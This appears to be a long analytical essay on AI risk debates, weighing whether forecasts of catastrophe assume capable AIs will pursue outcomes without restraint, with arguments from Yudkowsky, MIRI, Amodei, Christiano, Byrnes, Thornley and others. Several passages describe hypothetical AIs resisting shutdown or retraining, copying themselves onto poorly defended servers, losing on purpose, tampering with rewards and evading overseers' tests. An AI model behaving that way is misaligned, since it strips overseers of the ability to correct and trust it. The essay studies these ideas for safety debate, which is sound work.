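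This counts against part of the reply to the critics. If Yudkowsky used to argue for instrumental convergence whenever somebody doubted it, then his forecast rested partly on it. He did not abandon it in 2021, when he told Ngo that the danger was "in the territory itself". If building machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, whatever kind of system discovers it. It would be more accurate to say that his forecast never rested on instrumental convergence alone.

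It also did not rest on consequentialism alone. He once told Ngo why he thought everyone would die, and the explanation did not mention how minds choose. He said that people have to do certain dangerous things correctly on the first try, when one mistake is fatal, and before easier and deadlier technologies spread, and he expected them to fail.

### Blenders and Go programs

Yudkowsky explained more of what he means by "consequentialist" in a later conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, published in 2023. Alexander was puzzled that Yudkowsky considered GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, much less consequentialist than a person. It seemed to him that GPT-2 had a goal, to imitate text, and pursued it very consistently.

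Yudkowsky answered that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the drawer where the apples were and blended them, and did so in several houses. It would be reaching the same outcome from different starting points, which would be very unlikely unless something in it was steering toward that outcome.

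This behavioural test matches what was earlier called behavioural wanting. In his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky sometimes treated consequentialism as a property of the plan, so that even a mindless time machine would count as consequentialist if it produced whatever outputs led to more paperclips. Elsewhere he described a search that scores possible outcomes, which is a claim about how a mind works. He regards these as views of a single structure, and told Ngo that he did not know what exercises would teach people to see it. But a critic could grant that every successful plan leads to some outcome and still doubt that the system producing it ranks whole futures.

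He also treats consequentialism as a matter of degree and scope. By his account, programs like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because they rely so heavily on searching ahead. They are harmless because they search only over moves on the board. A more worrying Go program, he said, would lose on purpose so that people kept playing, or copy itself onto badly defended servers to win more games, without anyone having trained it to. So even Yudkowsky considers choosing by consequences dangerous only when the choices include actions in the wider world.

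Alexander also said that most children who are punished for stealing eventually acquire a real aversion to it, and only a few learn merely to avoid getting caught. He asked why AI should be different. Yudkowsky replied that everything Alexander had mentioned would go wrong at once, along with several other things. Even if one or three of them went as well as they do in children, he said, it would not be enough. His prediction rested on several expected failures, so refuting his claim about consequentialism would not by itself have changed his mind about the outcome.

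### A premise that is itself instrumental

Some of Yudkowsky's readers had trouble identifying the premise too. A user called Raemon asked about it on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. The post, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022), fictionalises a real conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Its title originally used "consequentialism" instead of "goal directedness". Raemon was tempted to call the idea "the main reason" alignment is hard, but remembered Yudkowsky's request and called it one reason.

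Wentworth, as this dialogue portrays him, starts from the familiar idea that most agents will want power and self-preservation, and adds that "consequentialism is convergently instrumental". He argues that consequentialism is a fairly simple and effective way to achieve goals, so anything that achieves goals efficiently will tend to approximate it. He then considers asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. He expects most of the plans that work to involve consequentialist agents acquiring resources in ways hostile to human values, because those values take far more information to specify than consequentialism does. Other people may imagine that half of the oracle's first hundred suggestions would be reasonable.

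On this account, the premise about minds is a special case of instrumental convergence, so it can hardly replace that thesis. It also has the gap that Thorstad found between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. To close the gap, training would have to find consequentialist methods because they work, and whether it does may depend on the task.

Ngo made this point in the comments. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" in the post with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, or taking over the galaxy. He said the argument would have the same structure each time, yet it is plainly wrong about chess, and he guessed that it was also wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it was right about taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer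 should be grouped with that task rather than with chess.

One commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, whereas starting a large company is both hard and entangled. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter pointed out that a powerful general agent told to win at chess might acquire resources first. Ngo agreed, but said this was very little evidence about his question of how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be.

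Yudkowsky could have accepted Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis, since he had conceded in 2021 that a fairly shallow system might prove a famous conjecture. They disagreed about tasks that involve forming hypotheses about the world and acting in it. Ngo accepted that the premise would become true at some level of difficulty, but he thought systems below that level could probably still produce a great deal of useful science, including help with alignment.

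### Amodei's charge, and MIRI's answer

Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In the sentence that caused the argument, he says the pessimists assume that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused" on a single narrow goal and will pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner".

Amodei cites Anthropic's research on its models against both. He says the models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations during pre-training, when they learn from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these "personas". Later training can also teach a model *how* to carry out its tasks, so that it doesn't have to derive its methods purely from its goals. If that remains true of more capable systems, the premise is false of them.

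MIRI replied in a public post that Amodei had repeated "a common misconception". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the post in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The post addressed only the words about a single narrow goal. In an accompanying comment, Yudkowsky also addressed the number of goals, saying that an AI wanting both paperclips and staples would behave just like one wanting only paperclips. To explain this, he described an AI that works out how many paperclips to expect from each action. That is consequentialist cognition almost exactly as Arbital defines it, so the reply took the second half of Amodei's sentence for granted.

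Amodei did misdescribe Yudkowsky in other ways. The pessimists he describes say that training will "inevitably" lead powerful AI to seek power or deceive people. In 2021 Yudkowsky had objected when Ngo's summary of his views used the word "will" without conditions, and said that catastrophe would result from what people seemed to be doing but was "not an inevitability". Amodei's pessimists also think an AI will discover in many training environments that power helps, and will generalise the lesson. Yudkowsky instead made a comparison with human evolution, in which people who got better at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another ended up able to build nuclear power plants, though no ancestor had ever practised that. Showing that training never rewards the pursuit of power would therefore answer the argument Amodei describes, but not Yudkowsky's.

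Amodei doesn't name the people he is criticising, so it is hard to say how serious these mistakes are. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, complained that this lets Amodei attack a weak argument without making clear whose it is.

One commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, who called the premise a "carefully argued conclusion", thought the accusation of strawmanning was false. The commenter agreed with Amodei that pessimists expect consequentialist AI and that today's language models are not consequentialist, as far as anyone can tell. They recommended Byrnes's essay as the better response because Byrnes accepts both points and argues that future systems will be different.

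"Hidden" was the wrong word. Yudkowsky had discussed consequentialism with Ngo for hours more than four years before Amodei's essay, and anyone could read the transcripts. Whether "assumption" was also wrong depends on how good the arguments for the premise are.

### Does Mowshowitz do without the premise?

Mowshowitz answered Amodei differently, denying that the case for worry assumes anything about consequentialism. He argued that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, especially to an agent still unsure what its final goal will be. He added that an AI guided by virtue ethics or by rules would want power too, though a rule-following AI might pursue it within its restrictions.

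That is the argument from usefulness that the critics complained about, so he can't reply here that forecasts rest on something else. His examples also establish less than he needs. A judge who would never take a bribe may still want the greater power of a seat on a higher court, but she follows her rules in seeking it and endangers nobody. An AI that sought power within its restrictions would be equally safe if the restrictions were good. An agent that counted humility or respect for other people's choices among the virtues might turn down power it could easily have.

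A few lines later, though, he makes a much stronger claim. He grants that present models are best understood as psychologically complex, but expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and "effectively act optimally". He thinks the complexity is a way of coping with limitations and will disappear as they do.

Whether this brings the premise back depends on what "optimally" means. An action is optimal only by some standard, just as the best move in chess depends on what counts as winning. If an advanced AI acts optimally by choosing whatever leads to the outcomes it ranks highest, then Mowshowitz has predicted consequentialist cognition, and it is unrestrained if only outcomes count in the ranking. If the ranking can also include the AI's own conduct, then an AI that cared about keeping promises would act optimally by never breaking one, and the danger would no longer follow from optimality.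 Only the first reading supports his alarm, so he still relies on the premise he declared unnecessary, now as a prediction about what minds become as they grow more capable.

He can consistently believe both that an AI would want power even if it were not a consequentialist and that it will end up behaving like one anyway. But only the second claim could support a near-certain forecast, and his evidence for it is thin. He says that humans also shed their psychological complexity when they become advanced enough in some field. A grandmaster may well lose the quirks in her play, but she doesn't start harming her opponents to win. In another LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, a commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson from research on expertise. Experts, the commenter argued, often see the right move at once because practice has shaped them to, while working everything out from its consequences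 is typical of beginners. The commenter conceded that nobody reaches the Moon without reasoning about consequences.

A second commenter in that discussion defended the pessimists on other grounds. They said instrumental convergence is a fact about the world that explains a good deal in economics, games and computer security. They argued that an AI that never showed it in any form would not be powerful enough to do what its makers wanted. When the first commenter suggested that the real disagreement was over how future AI would reason, the second replied that it didn't matter whether particular systems were "naturally" consequentialists, since consequentialism is powerful either way.

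Mowshowitz may not think catastrophe is nearly certain. He writes that the dangers will be there once AI is sufficiently advanced, and that the hope is to deal with them, perhaps by unexpected means. But he and the commenter who recommended Byrnes were both answering Amodei on behalf of people worried about AI, and they disagreed about whether those people need the premise.

| Author | Accepts the premise? | In what form |
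|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes, as a default | The first AIs able to do world-changing work will probably steer towards outcomes, though a theorem prover might not |
| MIRI, in its introduction to the problem | Yes | Solving long-horizon problems is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour |
| Bensinger | Not as a claim about minds | The danger lies in the plans that would succeed |
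| Wentworth, as Raemon retells him | Yes | Consequentialism is itself a useful means to most goals |
| Byrnes | Yes, for future AI | Today's language models are an exception |
| Mowshowitz | Says it is not required | Expects advanced AI to act optimally all the same |
| Commenter who recommended Byrnes | Yes | An argued conclusion about future AI |
| Commenter who defended instrumental convergence | Says it does not matter | Consequentialism is powerful whether or not a given AI uses it |
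| Ngo | In part | True above some level of difficulty, which may be well beyond useful science |
| Amodei | No | Training can shape how a model works as well as what it aims at |

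## Why think that solving hard problems requires pursuing outcomes?

In its shortest form, the premise is that building AIs that can do impressive enough things will tend to make them want things, in the behavioural sense of "want" (*Learning to Want*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book). Its defenders point to the obstacles in any long task, the difficulty of explaining great achievements in any other way, and theorems about rational choice. They often treat these as one argument, but they are separate arguments that support different conclusions.

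### The argument from obstacles

By 2023, language models could write essays and code without seeming to want anything, and some people asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, answered that the models were also bad at long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps, with unexpected events along the way. They couldn't, for example, carry out a large and novel engineering project or write a long book series with plenty of foreshadowing. He argued that the models' lack of wanting and their failure at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact", which seemed to him almost a tautology.

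In his review of the essay, Byrnes explained the idea by imagining how two groups would react to hearing that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals. People worried about AI would be relieved, while investors who want an AI that can run a company as well as Jeff Bezos would pay someone to fix the problem. If Soares is right, the investors can't get such an AI without also getting the pursuit of long-term goals that worries the first group.

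The search for a cancer drug shows why the two might go together. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report by researchers at MIRI who were writing for themselves, uses curing cancer as a typical example of the hard tasks people will want powerful AI to do. One measure of success would be a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. An AI working towards this might run into problems like these:

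- **The drug fails in animals.** A compound kills tumour cells in a dish but does nothing in mice, because their livers break it down within minutes. The AI could change the molecule, find another way to deliver it, or give up on it.
- **The tumours adapt.** A modified version works, but some tumours grow back and no longer respond. To find out what changed in them, the AI has to learn a laboratory technique that was not part of its training.
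- **A supplier closes.** Only one factory made a key ingredient. The AI must find another source or a different way to make the drug.
- **The evidence conflicts.** Another laboratory publishes results that contradict the AI's own. It has to judge which data to trust and which experiment would settle the matter.

Nobody could give the AI the right responses in advance, because nobody knows which problems will come up. The right responses also have little in common as actions, since one is a change to a molecule and another is a call to a factory. They are right because each brings a cure closer, so a system that reliably finds them must be able to recognise what brings a cure closer. It must also keep pursuing the cure, because if it switched to studying whatever looked interesting after every setback, it might do a lot of good research without ever producing a drug.

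According to MIRI, an AI that completes complex tasks over long periods needs general skill at anticipating and getting around obstacles, and a separate disposition to persist without becoming distracted. MIRI considers goal-directedness "very close to necessary" for superintelligence, which is a little weaker than its other statement that long-horizon problem-solving and goal-oriented behaviour are essentially the same thing.

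It is impractical for training to store a good response to every problem, because there are too many possible situations. Suppose the drug project has 20 stages and each can turn out in five ways. A complete plan would need a branch for each of the 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible sequences of results. An AI that works out what to do after seeing each result has to solve only 20 problems. The 2024 report makes this argument about the amount of computation required. It also argues that no stored response will fit an entirely new class of obstacle, but a system that has stored the *outcome* it is pursuing can still search for a way past it.

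The report also defines a consequentialist goal precisely. Let *A* be the AI's early actions, *S* the later state of the world and *G* the achievement of the goal. The goal is consequentialist if

P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*)

A task is purely about outcomes if, once we know how the world turned out, knowing what the AI did tells us nothing more about whether it succeeded. Curing a patient comes close to this. Following the rule "always act kindly" does not, because success depends on what the AI did along the way. Many tasks combine a desired outcome with rules about how to reach it, as in chess, where a player aims for checkmate but may make only legal moves.

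On this basis the MIRI researchers conclude that an AI capable of hard science will be "approximately" consequentialist, meaning that it will take actions that lead to the outcome well enough to cope with new obstacles about as difficult as those it has already overcome. They compare it to people, who often give up and yet have reshaped the planet. This is the fullest version of the argument from obstacles, and it supports something close to behavioural wanting. But the researchers also state that such an AI need not pursue the outcome by any means necessary, and that their argument does not rule out constraints on its behaviour.

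### Finding the best action without wanting the result

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought even Soares's conclusion was too strong. A system might be very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. Christiano suggested asking it the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

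In the drug project, scientists might ask such a system each day which experiment is most likely to bring a cure closer, then one day ask which would most quickly show that the drug is useless. A system that was pursuing a cure might resist or give a misleading answer, while one that was only good at answering questions would help as readily as before.

Christiano accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want", much as Gallow accuses others of doing with "incentivised". Language models already adapt to obstacles when asked to achieve X, but the person asking can change what they pursue by giving a different instruction. Christiano pointed out that arguments for catastrophe rely on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to test it properly. If any system that adapts to obstacles counts as wanting something, the claim that a system with wants will undermine its overseers'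 tests still needs proof.

Another participant replied by quoting an earlier comment on Raemon's dialogue, in which Soares argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game, because the right ones depend on what the opponent does. Planning is even harder in science, since a surprising experiment may force researchers to rethink their concepts. A complete plan would have to include all the rethinking they would do after every possible result.

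Soares therefore expected an oracle like the one in that dialogue to respond to a request for a very hard plan in one of four ways:

1. It finds no plan.
2. It runs out of time or memory.
3. It proposes a plan that involves running some other reasoning system as events unfold.
4. It asks for a continuous supply of observations and recommends one action at a time, which by default nobody else can understand.

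In the first two cases the oracle is useless. In the third, people have to make sure the other system is safe. In the fourth, the oracle is already steering events, and calling it an oracle only reassures people. Soares added that cancer might be an exception, because enormous amounts of fast trial and error might find a cure without much planning.

This is a strong argument against the idea of a single harmless document that tells people how to do something extraordinary. It is weaker against Christiano's system, which can answer a new question whenever something changes. A commenter made this point with a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and scores it by how much it seems to help. Training on those scores might teach the AI to choose actions that a reviewer will find promising, without making it want the result six months later. The commenter compared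 this to an employee with a short attention span whose manager cares about the long run. When somebody objected that employees do want things, such as to satisfy the boss, the commenter agreed but said that the danger depends a great deal on how far into the future those wants extend.

Soares's claim may still be true of the project as a whole. The scientists and the AI answering their questions together steer towards a cure and get around obstacles, so the group wants a cure in the behavioural sense. But the forecast is about what the AI would do if people tried to stop it. If the scientists went home, an AI that only answered questions would do nothing, while one that was itself pursuing a cure might carry on.

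The 2024 report argues that keeping people in that position would hold the work to roughly human speed, because a person who directs an AI's research has to understand both the problem and what the AI doesn't yet know. Its examples from the history of science include Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on how nerves carry signals, which was possible because some squid have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode. A reviewer might well have given a low score to an hour spent reading about squid. If the reviewer defers to the AI's judgement, then the AI is directing itself. If all this is right, there is good reason to expect that companies in a hurry will build systems that pursue outcomes on their own. But that would be a result of competition, and it doesn't show that a capable mind *must* work that way.

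Christiano also expected more powerful AIs to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason than Soares. He thought an AI that earns high rewards across many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably went with reward in training. He considered this closer to a tautology than Soares's claim was. His reasoning also makes the prediction depend on how developers train a system, so each new model provides some evidence. Soares instead tied wanting to the length and difficulty of the task.

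One of Soares's defenders replied that the essay's title mentions only "wanting", and that Christiano was attacking a claim about *hidden and uncontrollable* wanting. The defender proposed first agreeing that capable systems want things, then discussing whether people could see and change what those systems want. This is a sensible order, but it means the argument from obstacles doesn't prove the harder part of the case, that people would be unable to see and change what the systems want.

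Another commenter asked Soares for a prediction that could turn out false. The commenter's own prediction was that AIs would learn to write novels that readers liked as much as a typical bookshop novel, and would probably do so while remaining as tool-like as GPT-4. Others answered that nobody knew how to measure whether a system was "tool-like". If so, it is hard to know what would count against Soares's claim. The claim may seem like a tautology partly because anything that succeeds at a long task automatically counts as wanting to succeed.

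### Two explanations for impressive feats

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes considers an AI that can found innovative companies and run them for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, with no help from people. A system that chose its actions at random would almost never do these things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

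One explanation for an AI's abilities is consequentialism, meaning that the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and algorithms that plan with a model of the world tend to produce this. The other explanation is imitative learning, in which developers train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do the same. Byrnes believes that language models get almost all their abilities this way. Since the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless, the models aren't either. He therefore accepts that today's models are fairly benign but doesn't find this reassuring about superintelligence.

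He then considers two possible futures. In the first, language models always rely mainly on imitation. He argues that they would then never get far beyond the knowledge in their human-written data, and that superintelligence would come later from a different kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. In the second, somebody finds a way for language models to go arbitrarily far beyond that data. Byrnes thinks this would require giving them the full power of consequentialism. He considers the first future more likely, but reaches the same conclusion in both.

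A thought experiment from the discussion below his essay illustrates why he thinks imitation has a limit. People today have much the same brains as people in 30,000 BC, yet since then humans have invented writing, mathematics and industry with nobody to teach them. If someone sealed millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and left them there for the equivalent of thousands of years, would they make comparable progress?

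Byrnes believes that today's kind of language model could not develop whole new sciences, because he doubts it could hold them in its working text without changing its underlying network. His example is a model trained before anyone invented linear algebra, which then has to learn the entire subject from notes and answer tricky questions about it. If the models could update their own networks instead, they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would compound. Byrnes concludes that the test has to be whether ideas work, which amounts to an objective. Over the centuries, the models would learn more and more from that objective, and the influence of their original human data would fade.

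The influence of the original data could fade quickly. Suppose every round of learning replaces 10% of what shaped the system. After 50 rounds, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, would come from the original data. A commenter who works on this kind of learning suggested that developers could avoid this by continuing to train the system's character throughout. If a tenth of every round went to character, its share would stay at 10% however long the process lasted. The commenter also thought that an AI might judge new experiences by the values it already had, as people often do, and so reinforce those values. Fading is therefore not inevitable, though we don't know whether 10% would be enough.

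Byrnes's argument depends on his list of explanations being complete, and several readers asked how he knew it was. He answered that conventional programming can also produce impressive results, though he doesn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. He said that if there were another plausible approach, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is reasonable evidence from someone who knows the field, but it only covers ideas people have already had, and Byrnes himself expects superintelligence to come from algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

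Other readers doubted that imitation has the limit he describes. One argued that a perfect imitator of humans would invent writing too, because humans did. Byrnes answered with the sealed box, and the reader objected that he was mistaking language models' failure to imitate people well for a limit on imitation itself. Byrnes agreed that the models fall short. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the *process* by which Joe learned it well enough to create a new subject. The first of the two futures therefore rests on an empirical claim about what language models can learn, and AI's recent results in mathematics are one test of it.

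Byrnes also said he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped imitation, trained a system entirely by reinforcement learning from a random start and got something that wasn't ruthless. He would "probably" be confused if a system was benign after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. These tests are useful because they concern how developers train a system and don't require deciding whether it really wants something.

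### Habits and feedback

The LessWrong commenter who brought research on expertise into the debate over Amodei's essay describes one alternative to pursuing outcomes, called "shaped cognition". Suppose two AIs write software. One asks which actions would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and notices that taking over the world is a possible route. Training has shaped the other to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world and find no fault in it, but it goes back to writing code because it was never trying to maximise a probability.

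Byrnes's list leaves out this explanation, or at least makes it hard to see. Developers may reward an AI for results and still end up with a system that works by habit. Training selects behaviour by its consequences, but the trained system need not, just as a spider need not foresee a meal when it weaves a web. A skilled driver also brakes before thinking about what would happen otherwise, though she learned to brake because it avoids accidents.

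Habits are most useful in situations that resemble the ones that produced them. The argument from obstacles therefore has some force for new problems, because nobody can have a habit ready for a problem that no one has met before. The commenter also thinks habits and reasoning about consequences are usually mixed. Shaped cognition often includes some searching for a good result, and anyone reasoning about consequences relies on habit to decide which options to consider.

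That mixture may be the most realistic picture of a capable AI. A programming system could compare dozens of possible fixes for a bug by what each would do, but out of habit consider only changes to the program. It would choose by consequences within the task without ever ranking futures of the world. A sufficiently novel task might require a much wider search. Neither side has shown how wide the search must be for science at the level of a cancer cure, and the commenter did not think the case for shaped cognition was strong enough to justify building a very powerful AI.

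One group of researchers has suggested that the *feedback gap* is an important influence on whether a system learns to pursue outcomes. The gap covers how long an AI has to wait for feedback on an action, how uncertain that feedback is, and how much reasoning it takes to connect the two. A language model learning to predict text gets immediate feedback on each word. Its training rewards it for compressing patterns in human writing, not for planning. A system that receives a reward only after a long series of actions does better if it plans, learns about its own situation and influences what happens around it.

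They illustrate this with an AI that collects coins in a simple grid. If the coins are always in the same places, it can memorise a series of moves. If their positions vary, it has to learn to go to them wherever they are, and if someone adds obstacles, it has to learn to get around those too. If the definition of success also keeps changing, it may learn strategies that are useful for almost anything, such as gaining power, or it may find a way to tamper with the reward. To illustrate the two extremes, the researchers contrast language models after their initial training with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the gap, because the two kinds of system also differ in what they learn from and what they do.

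One of these researchers argued that proving consequentialism is inevitable requires showing both that AIs will inevitably face large feedback gaps, perhaps because of competition between companies, and that such gaps inevitably produce consequentialists. Otherwise the danger depends on choices that developers could make differently. A supporter of the premise replied that a small gap probably only slows the drift towards consequentialism, but conceded Amodei's point that nobody has yet produced a solid proof of the strong version of the claim.

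### Can theorems about rational choice settle it?

Some people have thought that mathematics already provides most of a proof. Yudkowsky told Ngo that many theorems indicate that a plan "lacking in clumsiness, is possessing of coherence". Coherence here means that an agent's choices fit together as if it were maximising expected utility. A coherence theorem links some set of rules for choosing to this kind of behaviour.

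The usual way to motivate such rules is a money pump. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to London, and London to Rome, and will always pay $1 to exchange a ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to London. She pays $1 to change it for Paris, another $1 to change that for Rome, and a third to change that for London. She now has the ticket she started with and $3 less. If she keeps trading, she will run out of money. The argument is that an advanced AI would not let anyone exploit it like this, so its preferences would have to be coherent.

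The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, lists four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options whose results may depend on chance:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The traveller violates this.
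- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences meet all four conditions. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this theorem contains nothing about exploitation. Writers on AI often cite theorems for a stronger claim, that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none establishes the claim.

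| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet the four conditions | Any penalty for breaking a condition |
| Savage | Much the same, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | Any penalty for breaking a condition |
| Dutch book | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into certain losses | Any condition on preferences |
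| Complete class | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Money pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms of expected utility theory carries a penalty, but Thornley argues that they fail for the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't, because the egg and the album are too different for a dollar to matter. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Someone who has one violates completeness, so she can't be maximising expected utility.

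Now suppose she has the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers to exchange them for the album, and she may agree, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The dealer then offers the egg, without the dollar, in return for the album. If she agrees, she has lost a dollar for nothing. But she can follow the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with the dollar when she took the album, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule protects it from every money pump for completeness without making it act against its preferences.

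Wentworth had proposed the simpler rule of trading only for something one strictly prefers. This also defeats the dealer, but it can prevent a person from gaining through a series of trades. Someone with only the egg would refuse to exchange it for the album, even if they could then have exchanged the album for the egg and a dollar.

Some readers thought Thornley had overstated his case. One objected that these are obviously theorems about coherence, whatever they leave out, and challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't behave foolishly. The reader added that an AI could break one of the conditions in a trivial way that never comes up in practice, and that although it would then not strictly maximise expected utility, it would hardly be safer. Thornley replied that he was denying a modest claim, that every agent who fails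 to maximise expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation.

Thornley has since used incomplete preferences to try to design what he calls a corrigible consequentialist, an AI that pursues outcomes but lets people correct it or shut it down. If such a design can work, an agent could choose by consequences without maximising expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser, though Thornley says their views of money pumps differ somewhat.

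Even if all the theorems did what people hoped, a problem that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised in 2018 would remain. *Any* behaviour maximises some utility function, provided that the function may depend on the whole history of what happens. Write *h*\* for the history that an agent actually produces, and define

U(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and U(*h*) = 0 for every other history

Any behaviour gets the highest possible score under some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that merely twitches, whose utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. The traveller who lost $300 can be coherent too. She may value exchanging tickets in that order, and regard a ticket to London after three exchanges as different from a ticket to London at the start. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments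 imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, so it does not logically require an agent to be goal-directed.

An obvious repair is to consider only utility functions that depend on outcomes. If the traveller cares only about which ticket and how much money she ends up with, she has clearly made a mistake. But this repair assumes that the agent cares about outcomes, which the argument was supposed to prove. The power-seeking theorems had the same problem, since their prediction for *Montezuma's Revenge* reversed when the rewards were for moves instead of situations.

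Several writers think Shah's point is correct but incomplete. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but maintains that coherence and goals are still importantly connected. Grace argues that coherence pushes toward goal-directed behaviour, even if it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose, for example, that the traveller already cares mostly about where she goes, but her preferences still run in a circle. Losing money gives her a reason to straighten them out, and she will then pursue the remaining destinations more consistently. An AI that already had rough goals might become more single-minded in a similar way, but the twitching creature would have no reason to change.

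So the coherence theorems are informative once we know roughly what an agent cares about and which resources it can waste, but we can't use them to determine whether it cares about outcomes in the first place. One commenter argued that training might make systems care about outcomes, because developers already reward language models for getting correct results. That would be a good reason to expect such systems, but it is based on how companies train AI and doesn't depend on the theorems.

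### How far each argument goes

The argument from obstacles strongly supports behavioural wanting, but mainly in the whole system of people and machines that completes a long task. It applies to the AI itself when the AI has to work for long periods without anyone choosing its next goal. Byrnes's argument concerns consequentialist cognition, because he claims that a system would get far beyond human knowledge by searching for ways to fulfil its desires. His argument makes such cognition likely in a system that has to create new sciences by itself, but much less certain in one that does difficult work with methods people already know. The coherence theorems show only that certain agents can be described *as if* they maximised expected utility, and without further assumptions that description fits an agent that just twitches as well as one that sets out to conquer.

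## If a capable system pursues outcomes, must it do so without restraint?

Suppose the argument from obstacles is right, and an AI that can run a research programme for years will steer towards outcomes and find a way past whatever blocks it. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on the AI treating people as obstacles. MIRI moves quickly to that conclusion, arguing that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who interferes is an obstacle "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle". Switching the AI off or giving it a new goal would also interfere, so on this argument the AI would try to prevent both. MIRI adds that the machinery that makes the AI dangerous is also what makes it work at all, so developers have no separate "badness" circuit to watch.

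But humans are also good at getting past obstacles, and most of them have a motive not to harm other people along the way. Most people who would knock down a wall to extend their kitchen would not attack a neighbour for objecting to the plans. A forecaster who predicts unrestrained consequentialism also has to claim that the AI will lack any such motive, or that its other motives will overpower it.

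### The stadium builder

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an essay on LessWrong, maintains that MIRI never supplies this addition. The essay uses "diagnostic dilution" for the mistake of replacing a specific description with a vaguer one and then reasoning from that. For example, someone guessing how many children a stranger has might reason that the answer is a whole number that a computer could store in 32 bits. More than 99.9% of such numbers are above a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children. The mistake is ignoring that the number counts children.

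One commenter objected that the example works only if every number is equally likely. Another tried a more sensible guess, based on how programmers use such numbers, that made small values much more common. The resulting estimate of family size was less absurd but still bad.

The essay's next example is an AI that builds football stadiums by itself. It has to cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and local groups, and spend its money on finishing the stadium instead of on an amazing statue outside, so it pursues goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, so the stadium builder probably will too.

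The author admits that this is a caricature of MIRI's argument, but thinks it has the same structure. We imagined what it takes to build a stadium and concluded that the AI pursues goals. Yet nothing in the work we imagined requires eliminating anyone, and the danger appears only after we replace "builds stadiums" with "pursues goals".

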